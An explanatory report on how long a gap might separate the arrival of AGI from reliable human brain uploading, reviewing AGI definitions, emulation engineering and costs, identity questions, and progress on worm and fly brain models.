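# AGI before brain uploading: how long the gap could last and what it would put at risk

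## What AGI and brain uploading are, and what the gap between them means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at almost all cognitive work. Brain uploading is a proposed technique for copying a person's brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy thinks and behaves as that person would. The aim is for the person to carry on there. Nobody has uploaded a person, and AI researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists. This report is about how long biological humans would have to live alongside AGI before any of them could upload, if AGI comes first, and why that might matter. That period is the "gap" in the report's title, and some people call it the interregnum.

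In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) argued that people who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely". If he is right, AI can outpace people during the gap, and people will have no way to catch up. AI could also do lasting harm in that time, and people will die who might otherwise have uploaded. The length of the gap matters for all of this. Most adults alive at the start would live through a five-year gap but not a sixty-year one.

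### What counts as AGI

Companies and forecasters set different standards for AGI. 吴 (2026) explains in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* that OpenAI's 2018 charter uses an economic standard, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This standard does not require consciousness, emotion or humanlike thinking. Google DeepMind instead grades AI on five levels, by how well it performs and how broad its abilities are. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which AGI is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

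The choice began to matter in practice in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had arrived. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither gave a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. Astra's results were uneven. On ARC-AGI-3, which measures how well a model works out the rules of an unfamiliar environment, it scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests and 62.7% in the standard set-up. On AutomationBench, which 吴 describes as closer to real office work, it scored 41.4%.

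Other researchers would date AGI much earlier, or say it is still to come. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI came with the first large language models, because mastering language opened up an unlimited range of tasks. He and Peter Norvig of Stanford had written in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived. He separates breadth from level of ability, since a pocket calculator can be superhuman but narrow. By that standard, the early language models were general despite being barely articulate. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first.

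An emulated human brain would also be a general intelligence running on a computer. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) lists whole brain emulation as one of three routes to AGI, alongside building it from scratch and basing it loosely on the brain's principles. The gap therefore concerns AGI that is not copied from a particular brain. If AGI arrived through emulation, there might be no gap.

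### How researchers would build an emulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the basic idea as scanning a particular brain's structure in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. The paper treats "uploading" as an informal name for the same thing. It helps to distinguish the two, though, because uploading involves the hope of living on as a result, while scientists could emulate a mouse or an anonymous donor's brain without anyone having that hope.

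*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed recent account of the steps. Researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living brain, either with electrodes or by making the cells fluoresce as they fire and filming them through a microscope. They may also switch chosen neurons on or off to see which cells drive which. They use the recordings to set the model's parameters, since a wiring map does not show how strongly or quickly neurons respond, and later to check the finished model. In humans, researchers can make such recordings only in clinical settings and only from very small regions, so they would have to infer most of a human brain's function from its structure.

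After death, technicians fix the brain with chemicals to preserve its structure, remove it and cut it into sections that are often just tens of nanometres thick. They image each section, usually with an electron microscope, finely enough to show single synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. Software aligns the images and traces every neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their synapses. Electron microscopes pick up little about the molecules that determine how strong a synapse is. Partly for that reason, researchers are drawn to expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses, while keeping molecular labels in place.

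Modellers then describe each neuron with equations. In the simplest models, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold, while in more elaborate ones the equations describe the ion channels in the cell's membrane. The modellers adjust the parameters until the network reproduces the recorded activity. Finally, they connect the network to a simulated or robotic body in some environment, so that it receives sensory signals and produces movements. They compare its behaviour with the original's and collect better data where the two differ.

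Present methods of scanning a brain at the level of synapses destroy it, so a person's body could not survive this procedure. Chalmers described two alternatives. In gradual uploading, tiny devices would each learn the behaviour of one neuron and then replace it, until a computer did all the brain's processing. In nondestructive uploading, a scanner would record the brain's fine detail from outside, but he wrote that no such technology was on the horizon.

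Brain uploading doesn't require a theory of how the brain produces thought. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that an emulator needs an inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change from moment to moment, and that intelligent behaviour would follow from these even if nobody understood how. Their argument depends on scale separation, meaning that below some level of detail, perhaps that of synapses or molecular concentrations, finer details don't matter to what the brain does. If no such level exists, whole brain emulation is infeasible, as they acknowledged, and the gap between AGI and uploading would never end.

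### Imitating a person and copying a brain

An emulation has to behave like the original for the same internal reasons. A simulation, in the sense used by both Sandberg and Bostrom and Zanichelli and colleagues, only has to match the outputs. Sandberg and Bostrom gave a formal version. Suppose a system has a state *x*(*t*), takes inputs *I*, and produces outputs *O*(*t*), with

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)) and *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)).

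Here *f* is the rule that changes the state and *g* is the rule that turns the state into behaviour. A second system, with state *X* and rules *F* and *G*, simulates the original if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the original if *F* = *f* as well, once the states of the two systems are paired one-to-one.

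Strictly speaking, no brain model could pass even the weaker test for long, because brains probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences between two systems grow until the systems diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore relaxed the requirement. Real brains work despite being noisy, so a model whose errors are smaller than that noise would behave in a way practically indistinguishable from how the original brain might have behaved.

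Zanichelli and colleagues illustrated the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that it had none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so a better language model would not solve the problem.

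More records might help somewhat. Chalmers thought it "not out of the question" that a superintelligent AI could use brain scans, video, writings and the testimony of others to reconstruct something close to a particular person, because the known structure of human brains narrows the possibilities. He called this reconstructive uploading. If it worked, AGI could shorten the gap for people who had left good records. But he did not estimate how much information would be enough. Like the diary model, this method could not recover a memory that left no trace in any record.

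### When the gap would end

Someone will presumably announce the first human brain emulation, but that may not mean anyone has managed to upload. Sandberg and Bostrom's graded success criteria show how far short of an upload an emulation could fall.

| Stage | What it takes | Would the gap be over? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete scan and brain database | A full high-resolution scan, with the brain's parts mapped in a database | No. Nothing is running yet |
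| Functional brain emulation | A running model with brain-like activity, such as the patterns of deep sleep or waking | No |
| Species-generic emulation | The full range of human behaviour and capacity to learn | No. The model is humanlike but is nobody in particular |
| Individual emulation | Activity closer to one person's brain than to anyone else's, with most of that person's memories and skills | For one person, on a loose reading |
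| Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a human role; at the limit, people who knew the original cannot tell the difference | For one person, on a stricter reading |
| Mind and personal identity emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind, and a true continuation of the original person | Depends on unsettled philosophy |

Chalmers treated the last row as two separate problems. On consciousness, he leaned towards functionalism, the view that the right causal organisation is enough, and against the view that only biological systems can be conscious. He asked what would happen if engineers replaced a person's neurons one by one with circuits that do exactly the same job, leaving the person's behaviour unchanged. If consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing one tiny component would have ended it. If it faded, the person would go on insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers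 found both hard to believe and concluded that consciousness would stay. He found survival a harder problem. If a scan leaves the original person, Dave, alive beside his upload, it is natural to say that the biological man is Dave and the upload is not, and it is hard to see why destroying the biological man should change that. Yet if engineers replaced 1% of Dave's brain each month for a hundred months, it would be just as hard to name the month in which he died, and speeding up the process does not obviously make a difference. Chalmers leaned towards survival, but said he would hesitate before destructive uploading and judged gradual uploading the safest kind. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that he cited, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives teletransportation, a closely related case, and 31% thought it was death. We can ask about timing without settling either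 problem, if we assume that a faithful copy of a particular person's brain is possible and that some people would accept it as a way to go on living. For anyone who thinks destructive uploading is death, a forecast of uploading is only a forecast of copies, and the gap may last until gradual uploading is possible, or may never end.

A single success would also fall well short of reliable uploading, which is what a person deciding whether to upload would want. The copy would have to be faithful, and Zanichelli and colleagues distinguished faithfulness from whether a model counts as an emulation. They proposed the "minimal brain emulation" as a baseline for the properties a model needs to qualify, and reserved the term "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the original's neurons. A model could meet both conditions and still be a poor likeness. A model at the top of their scales for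 behaviour has a complete personality profile, responds properly to situations unlike any in its data, and keeps learning over years.

Someone would then have to verify the likeness, and the field has no standard way to do so. Zanichelli and colleagues called for testing behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances, as well as predictions of neural activity. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested generating artificial brain tissue in software, where the true wiring is known, cutting it into virtual slices, and checking how well the reconstruction methods recover the network. That would test the scanning and tracing, but not whether the finished upload matches the person. Destructive scanning leaves no living original, so the upload could be compared only with earlier recordings and with what people remember of the original. Conversation would also be weak evidence, because once AGI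 exists, imitations of particular people will presumably be much better than the diary model, and a good one might convince the person's family as well as an upload could.

The procedure would also have to work reliably, because a person has only one brain, whereas a laboratory that ruins a sample from a mouse can use another mouse. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that emulation requires handling much larger volumes of tissue than usual, with far less tolerance for damage. The procedure would also have to be available to many people. A technique that copied one billionaire, after years of work by a large team, would end the gap only for that billionaire.

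The length of the gap is the date of reliable uploading minus the date of AGI, so it depends on what counts as each. If the language models of 2023 were AGI, the gap has already lasted about three years. If AGI means outperforming top experts at virtually everything, the gap has not begun, though *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance of such AI before 2028. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first individual emulation runs in 2050 and that uploading becomes reliable and widely available in 2070. The gap would then last 27 or 47 years counting from 2023, and 22 or 42 years counting from 2028. In this example, whether AGI is already here changes the length by five years, and whether the gap ends with the first emulation or with reliable, widely available uploading changes it by twenty.

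## Engineering reviews: what emulating a human brain requires

Two technical reviews describe what engineers would have to do to emulate a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote the first in 2008, after a workshop in Oxford for neuroscientists, computer scientists and nanotechnologists, and Zanichelli and colleagues wrote the second in 2025. The reviews agree on most of the engineering but differ on what would most limit progress. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the main limits to be computing power and money for large scanning facilities. By 2025 computers had come much closer to what a human emulation might need, and Zanichelli and colleagues considered a shortage of data the more fundamental limit.

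The list of necessary abilities changed too. In 2008 the list consisted of scanning a brain, interpreting the scan as a software model, and running the model. By 2025 it had become recording the activity of living brains, mapping their structure, and running the model. Recording became a separate requirement because researchers still cannot work out from a scan how each neuron will behave.

### How much detail the model needs

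Sandberg and Bostrom described eleven levels of detail, from programs that represent thinking in the abstract (level 1) to quantum interactions between molecules (level 11). In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus appeared to be that emulation would need a level of detail between 4 and 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought that early emulations might need parts of levels 8 and 9. The neuroscientist John Fiala, who proposed the scale, thought that level 4 was the lowest level that could capture what is specific to one person's brain.

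The table gives their rough estimates for running a human emulation in real time. A petabyte is a million gigabytes.

| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (petabytes) | Calculations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Each neuron's firing and the state of each synapse | 8 | 10^18 |
| 5 | The same, plus ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of the neuron | 10 | 10^22 |
| 6 | The same, plus concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolic chemicals | 1,000 | 10^25 |
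| 8 | The same, plus proteins and the states of protein complexes | 100,000 | 10^27 |

Nobody has narrowed this range much since. Zanichelli and colleagues thought researchers could find the right level of detail only by building models of small animals and seeing which details they can leave out. Until then, any single estimate of what emulating a human brain requires depends on a guess about that level.

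### Recording living brains

Neural recording has improved about a hundredfold since 2008. Zanichelli and colleagues measured this by multiplying the number of neurons recorded at once by the number of useful measurements per second, capped at 200. Electrodes went from recording a few hundred neurons at a time to several thousand. Calcium imaging, the main fluorescence method, went from a few thousand to about a million in the mouse cortex.

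Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to pick out single spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send. The closest attempts cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. Calcium signals are too slow to tell apart successive spikes in many neurons. Most recordings last minutes or hours, with the animal's head held still.

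Larger brains are much harder to record. The million-neuron mouse recording sampled each neuron twice per second, or two million measurements per second. Recording all of a mouse's roughly 70 million neurons 200 times per second would take 14 billion measurements per second, 7,000 times as many. Brain tissue also scatters light, so microscopes can resolve single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres, while a human brain is about 93 millimetres high. Optical recording usually requires genetic modification, so in people researchers rely on electrodes. During brain surgery, one probe has recorded about 100 neurons at once, or about one in 860 million, for 10 to 20 minutes.

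Zanichelli and colleagues expect that complete recordings of a human brain at this resolution will never be possible. Covering the brain with electrodes would take an impossible number of implants and do too much damage. They think swarms of tiny implanted sensors, called "neural dust", might make such recordings possible in mice, though this is speculative. The gradual uploading that Chalmers described would need devices at least that capable. Without them, anyone who wants to upload depends on what scientists can learn from a dead brain.

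### Mapping the wiring

Preserved tissue does not move or decay, so laboratories can image it for as long as they like. This makes mapping a human brain a problem of scale. The 2008 workshop wanted images with elements of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, and Zanichelli and colleagues used 10-nanometre cubes, which have nearly the same volume. At that resolution, a mouse brain would need about one exabyte of storage and a human brain 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes, or 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of about 16 zettabytes for all the digital storage in the world in 2025, so one uncompressed scan of a human brain would take up at least an eighth of it.

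One compression method shrinks electron microscope images up to 128-fold without harming the later tracing of neurons. At that ratio, a scan of a human brain would take up about 20 exabytes, which large technology companies could probably store.

Microscopes are a harder constraint. Twenty of the fastest electron microscopes, each scanning with 91 beams, would need to run continuously for about four years to image one mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging a human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. Advanced instruments cost $0.5 million to $10 million each, so the microscopes alone would cost $15 billion to $300 billion. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged in enough detail to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole.

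Tracing and proofreading come next. A nerve fibre one millimetre long can pass through 50,000 images, and a single tracing mistake can cut it in two or join it to a neighbour. Researchers had fully proofread only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in the human sample when they released it. Correcting just the local branches of one output fibre in the mouse cortex takes about 40 hours, or about $400 even at $10 an hour.

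Expansion microscopy could ease several of these problems at once. Using a method called LICONN, researchers swelled mouse brain tissue about 16-fold and imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of it in 6.5 hours on an ordinary laboratory microscope. They could trace neurons about as accurately as with electron microscopy, and could also label particular proteins at the synapses. The microscope collected data about a tenth as fast as a multi-beam electron microscope, but the same preparation should work with faster optics.

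Another method, PRISM, aims to reduce proofreading. Viruses carry genes for 18 marker proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes its own combination, which works as a barcode. Software can then recognise two fragments as parts of one neuron even if the tissue between them is missing. In mouse tissue, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as it was with a single-colour label. Neurons have to be alive to make the proteins, so uploading a person this way would require gene delivery throughout the brain before death. The best viruses injected into the bloodstream reach only 5–20% of brain cells. Imaging in 30 colours would also multiply the size of a human scan by 30 before compression.

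### What a human connectome would cost

The map of the worm's roughly 300 neurons, made by hand and published in 1986, cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent larval zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron, including preparation, imaging, tracing and proofreading. Multiplying the cost per neuron by the number of neurons gives a rough estimate of what mapping a larger brain would cost.

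| Price per neuron | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| $16,500 (worm, 1986) | $1.2 trillion | $1.4 quadrillion |
| $100 (recent larval zebrafish) | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 (hypothetical) | $70 million | $86 billion |
| 1 cent (hypothetical) | $700,000 | $860 million |

To map one human brain for $1 billion, laboratories would have to cut the price per neuron to a little over one cent, about an 8,600-fold drop from the zebrafish price. From the worm to the zebrafish, the price per neuron fell 165-fold.

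Even this is optimistic, because a mammal's neurons are bigger and harder to trace. Average brain volume per neuron is about 290 cubic micrometres in a fly, 6,300 in a mouse and 14,000 in a human, so a laboratory would have to image nearly fifty times as much tissue per neuron for a human as for a fly. Proofreading is worse, since the $400 cost for one mouse cortical neuron is already four times the full cost of a zebrafish neuron and leaves out the long branches to distant parts of the brain.

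The average human neuron may cost much less to proofread than a cortical one, because about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, where most are small and simple. But the cortex alone has about 16 billion neurons, and proofreading them at $400 each would cost $6.4 trillion.

Automation could quickly lower these costs. In 2025 a group at Google and elsewhere described PATHFINDER, an AI system that increased proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality images of mouse brain. If the $400 fell by the same factor, proofreading the human cortex would cost about $76 billion. But nobody has shown that the gain carries over to human tissue, and the $76 billion would not cover imaging.

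These prices are for one brain, and widely available uploading would require a new map for every person. At one cent per neuron, each map would still cost $860 million. Bringing that down to $100,000 would require a price of about a ten-thousandth of a cent per neuron.

### Running the model

Computing hardware is the least discouraging of the requirements. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom expected processing needs to be harder to meet than memory needs. The supercomputer El Capitan now performs about 1.7 × 10^18 calculations per second, more than their estimate for level 4, but its 5.4 petabytes of fast memory are less than the 8 petabytes they thought level 4 would need.

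The general cause of this reversal is that peak processing speed has improved about threefold every two years, while the speed of moving data to and from memory has improved only 1.6-fold and the speed of the links between chips 1.4-fold. This gap slows brain models more than most programs, because each neuron sends signals to thousands of others, many of them on different chips, and processors sit idle until the data arrives.

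Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the requirements for two kinds of human brain model. The simpler uses basic threshold neurons. The more complex divides each neuron into five electrical compartments and includes synapses that briefly strengthen or weaken with use. They concluded that the complex version would need something close to xAI's Colossus, a cluster that had 100,000 AI chips when they assessed it. Sandberg and Bostrom's level 5 would need far more, thousands of El Capitans, but their earlier estimate assumed about 10,000 compartments per neuron instead of five. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to what a faithful copy needs.

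A change in programming could save much of the work. Suppose a brain has *N* neurons with *p* synapses each, and each neuron fires *F* times per second. A program that updates every synapse at every time step Δ*t* makes *Np*/Δ*t* updates per second. A program that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives makes *NpF*. The saving is

(*Np*/Δ*t*) / (*NpF*) = 1/(*F*Δ*t*).

With one spike per second and time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the theoretical saving is a factor of 10,000. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a real saving of perhaps a few orders of magnitude, because tracking the spikes also takes computation and detailed neuron models change continuously even between spikes.

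Researchers have already run models with as many neurons as a human brain. Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion simple neurons with 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics chips. The model ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, so simulating one day of activity would take two to four months. A human brain probably has more synapses, between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. The researchers had no map of these synapses and based the model's connections on brain scans that show only the broad routes between regions, so the model was not a copy of any particular person's brain.

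These figures cover only running a finished model. Zanichelli and colleagues could not give a general estimate for fitting its parameters to data, which may also take a great deal of computing. A virtual body and surroundings would take little computing by comparison. Sandberg and Bostrom put a convincing environment at several hundred trillion calculations per second, far below even level 4.

### Why a wiring map is not enough

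A perfect human connectome would not be enough to emulate a brain, because two neurons with the same shape and connections can behave differently. How a neuron responds depends on which ion channels it has and where they are. A synapse's effect depends on its receptors and on the chemical it releases. Electron microscopes show little of this. They also tend to miss gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells and are only about two nanometres wide.

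Recordings of normal activity would help less than they might seem to, because many different combinations of settings can make a model produce the same activity. A good match therefore does not prove that the settings are right. The errors may show only in new situations, which an upload would meet every day. To find out how one neuron affects another, researchers have to stimulate the first and record from the second.

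A connectome makes such experiments more manageable by showing which neurons are in direct contact. A fly's 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion ordered pairs, but only about 0.01% of those pairs are in direct contact, which leaves roughly two million to test. Experimenters could plausibly do this in flies by using light to switch genetically modified neurons on and off, but they cannot do it throughout a living human brain.

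Some signals do not follow the wiring. Neuromodulators such as dopamine, and small proteins called neuropeptides, can spread beyond a single synapse and change how groups of neurons respond, sometimes for a long time. Most brain models leave these chemicals out. Studies of the mouse brain have found 500 to 850 peptides, about half of them classical neuropeptides, but researchers have working sensors for only about 12 to 15 neuromodulators and neuropeptides.

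An emulation must also be able to learn. A scan captures the brain at one moment, but a person's synapses keep changing, some within minutes and others over weeks. An emulation therefore needs the rules that govern these changes as well as the starting point. Neither of the models whose requirements Zanichelli and colleagues estimated includes long-term changes in synapses, so an upload built from either one might remember its childhood but could not form new memories.

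Researchers could address this by learning how structure predicts function in animals where they can measure both, then applying those rules to human scans. This requires recordings and a wiring map from the same animal, and such paired data are rare. The largest such dataset in a mammal comes from MICrONS, a US research consortium. Its researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex and then imaged a cubic millimetre of the same tissue. By January 2025 they had proofread about 1,700 of the output fibres. The images also contain little molecular information.

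Some evidence suggests that modellers could infer a synapse's properties from its structure. Holler and colleagues measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, then imaged them, and found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. The LICONN researchers trained software to predict the locations of certain synaptic proteins from structure alone. If many properties can be predicted this way, a good enough scan may contain most of what modellers need.

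But rules learned in one species may fail in another. Wildenberg and colleagues found that neurons in macaque cortex receive two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than neurons in mouse cortex. Testing single neurons in living human brain tissue removed during surgery would catch some errors, but researchers could not check the rules across a whole human brain. Small, systematic errors might produce an emulation of a generic human brain rather than a particular person's. That could be very useful for research on brain disease, but it would not be an upload.

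More money and faster computers may not be enough to emulate a human brain, because nobody can estimate how many experiments it will take to learn to infer function from structure, even though engineers can estimate how many microscopes a scan would take. Nor can anyone be sure that current scans preserve the information needed to infer function.

### The people and the money

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly toward brain emulation. They thought the total was probably still under 5,000 when it included people doing overlapping work in neuroscience, hardware and software. Progress so far has been slow partly because so few people have worked on it.

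Funding is small compared with the costs above. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health started BRAIN CONNECTS, a five-year, $150 million programme of 11 projects to develop tools for mapping connections across whole brains. One project, a $33 million effort led by Harvard, aimed to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, about 2% of the mouse brain. Changes in the agency's priorities in early 2025 seem to have disrupted its funding, although the technical work appears to have continued.

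Some of the newest funding for brain mapping is for comparing brains rather than mapping larger ones. Davi Bock of the University of Vermont, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind the complete wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain, is leading a $19 million effort to open up large-scale electron microscopy to other biologists. According to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), he plans a service for smaller, comparative projects instead of another "Mount Everest" connectome. Comparing many brains would show how much wiring varies between individuals, which could help emulation indirectly, but the project will not bring a human map much closer. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, wrote that emulating a human brain would take something like an entire data centre and "an unprecedented financial commitment",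 which nobody has made.

### Why a digital twin is not an emulation

In November 2026, Stanford University announced a project that sounds much closer to uploading. Its researchers plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on them to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that questions remain about whether the project is feasible or scientifically useful. It also reports that the venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife Mary Stevens and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are funding the project, and that Stanford would not disclose the sum.

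The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten campaigns, each of which will add another area of mental life to one predictive model. In the first, volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, answer memory questions and describe what they experienced. The researchers will record brain activity with a powerful MRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen, and magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields of active neurons.

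Neither functional MRI nor magnetoencephalography can resolve single neurons. Each cubic millimetre of an MRI scan combines the activity of tens of thousands of them, and the blood signal takes about ten seconds to rise and fall. Magnetoencephalography is much faster but blurs activity over larger areas. The finished model may predict very well which parts of a brain will respond to a film. By both reviews' definitions, it would still be a simulation rather than an emulation, because the scans contain no map of the synapses from which it could copy the causes of that response.

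Earlier models of this kind show how much brain activity can be predicted without copying a brain. Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* describes a digital twin of the mouse visual cortex, trained on the brain activity of mice watching action films, that could predict how neurons would respond to new images. Several mice shared its central network, and the researchers retrained only the input and output parts for each new animal. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) describes TRIBE v2, a Meta model trained on over 1,000 hours of MRI scans from 720 people, which can predict brain responses in people whose scans were not in its training data. This is useful for neuroscience, but it is possible because the model relies on what people's brains have in common, and an upload would need to capture how one person's brain differs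 from others.

The name "digital twin" adds to the confusion, because IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) uses it for something that recreates a single brain and can still learn and adapt as the original would, which is close to an emulation. Stanford's scans could not be used to build such a copy, but they might one day help to check one, since a faithful emulation of a volunteer should produce similar large-scale activity when it watches the same film.

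## Experiments: how far digital worms, flies and mice have got

Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of a worm's nervous system and of several fruit fly brains, and have built computer models from those maps that reproduce some of the animals' behavior. None of the models behaves like a whole animal. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fly. Neuroscientists disputed the claim, partly because a virtual fly can look convincing even if its brain model does very little.

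### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a wiring map of them since 1986. They have built many partial models of the worm but have not yet emulated it, so a wiring map alone is probably not enough to emulate an animal. The open-source projects OpenWorm and c302 describe the worm's neurons in a standard format, and *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) drew on this work to simulate worm neurons on a chip designed to work like a network of neurons.

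*A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a model of about 15 neurons that control crawling and receive input from over 100 others. The researchers set its parameters using recordings of the worm's brain. The model reproduced the worm's seemingly random switches between crawling forward and backing up.

Other researchers have tried to predict the worm's brain activity without modelling its biology. Zanichelli and colleagues describe neural networks that were trained on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. These networks, which are simulations rather than emulations, received no sensory input and produced no movement.

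### Maps of the fly

In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published the first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Proofreading the first version took the equivalent of 33 years of work (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). The map left out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, where about 15,000 neurons turn the brain's commands into movements. The neurobiologist Rachel Wilson described the earlier maps as "kind of a brain in a vat" (The Transmitter, *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals*).

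Two fly maps published in 2026 include the nerve cord, so modellers can now follow a path from a sensory neuron to a motor neuron within one animal. The first, BANC, came from a female and appeared in June. Berg, Beckett and colleagues published the second, from a male, in September in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (2026). Its preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), counted 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the male map the largest brain map to date. Even with AI doing much of the tracing, the map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

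### A whole fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the FlyWire map into a running model of about 127,400 neurons. Each is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron. Incoming signals push its voltage up or down, the voltage leaks back towards a resting level, and the neuron fires and resets if the voltage reaches a threshold. For a neuron with voltage *v* and total input *g*,

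*T* d*v*/d*t* = *g* − (*v* − *V*) and *τ* d*g*/d*t* = −*g*.

*V* is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts, and the threshold is −45. The constants *T* (20 milliseconds) and *τ* (5 milliseconds) set how quickly the voltage and the input fade. When another neuron fires, *g* changes 1.8 milliseconds later by

*w* = ±0.275 millivolts × the number of synapses between the two neurons.

The sign is positive if the neuron that fired is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory. Software predicts each neuron's type from the microscope images. With these values, it takes about 160 excitatory synapses active at once to make a resting neuron fire. The researchers took all the other constants from earlier work and adjusted only the 0.275.

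The researchers tested the model by switching on its sugar-sensing neurons. Activity spread to MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube, as it does in a real fly. This happened in every simulation with the true wiring, but in only 1 of 100 after they shuffled the connection strengths.

They also activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, in the model and in living flies, to see which ones made the feeding tube extend. The model was right about 101 of them, but only 14 types had any effect in living flies, so always predicting "no effect" would have been right about 92. Stronger evidence for the model is that 10 of the 11 types it predicted would extend the tube did so in living flies.

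Some of the model's predictions were new. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to mildly salty food, but the model predicted that these neurons suppress feeding, though too weakly to stop a fly from eating very sweet food. Experiments on living flies confirmed both predictions. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of sensory neurons connect directly to the same cell, and the model correctly predicted that only one group would strongly activate it.

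The researchers could check 164 predictions, and 91% held. Without the test of 106 types, the figure was 84%. The model did badly with inhibitory neurons, because all its neurons are silent until someone activates them, and a silent neuron has no activity to suppress. It also leaves out electrical connections, neuropeptides and internal states such as hunger. Real flies need a neuron type called Usnea for normal feeding, but it had no such role in the model, probably because it works through neuropeptides. Signals of this kind may also help explain why the worm is so hard to model, since Shiu and colleagues note that activity in the worm's brain does not spread as one would predict from its wiring alone.

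### A visual system trained to detect motion

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) used machine learning to fill in what the wiring map leaves out. Its model covers the fly's motion-detecting pathways, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types. The map fixed which neurons connect and by how many synapses, but left 734 numbers unknown, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds and how strong a single synapse is between two types. The researchers adjusted these numbers until the network could detect motion in film clips.

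The model received no recordings of real neurons, yet its activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The models taken together correctly predicted whether each of the 32 cell types with a known preference responds more to light getting brighter or darker.

Training still did not fully determine how the model's cells behaved. The researchers trained 50 versions with the same wiring on the same task, and the results differed for a cell type called T4c, which responds to upward motion in real flies. T4c responded most to upward motion in some versions, responded most to downward motion in others, and had no preference in others. The versions with the correct upward preference did best at the task, but their average error was 5.297, only slightly lower than the 5.316 of versions with a downward preference.

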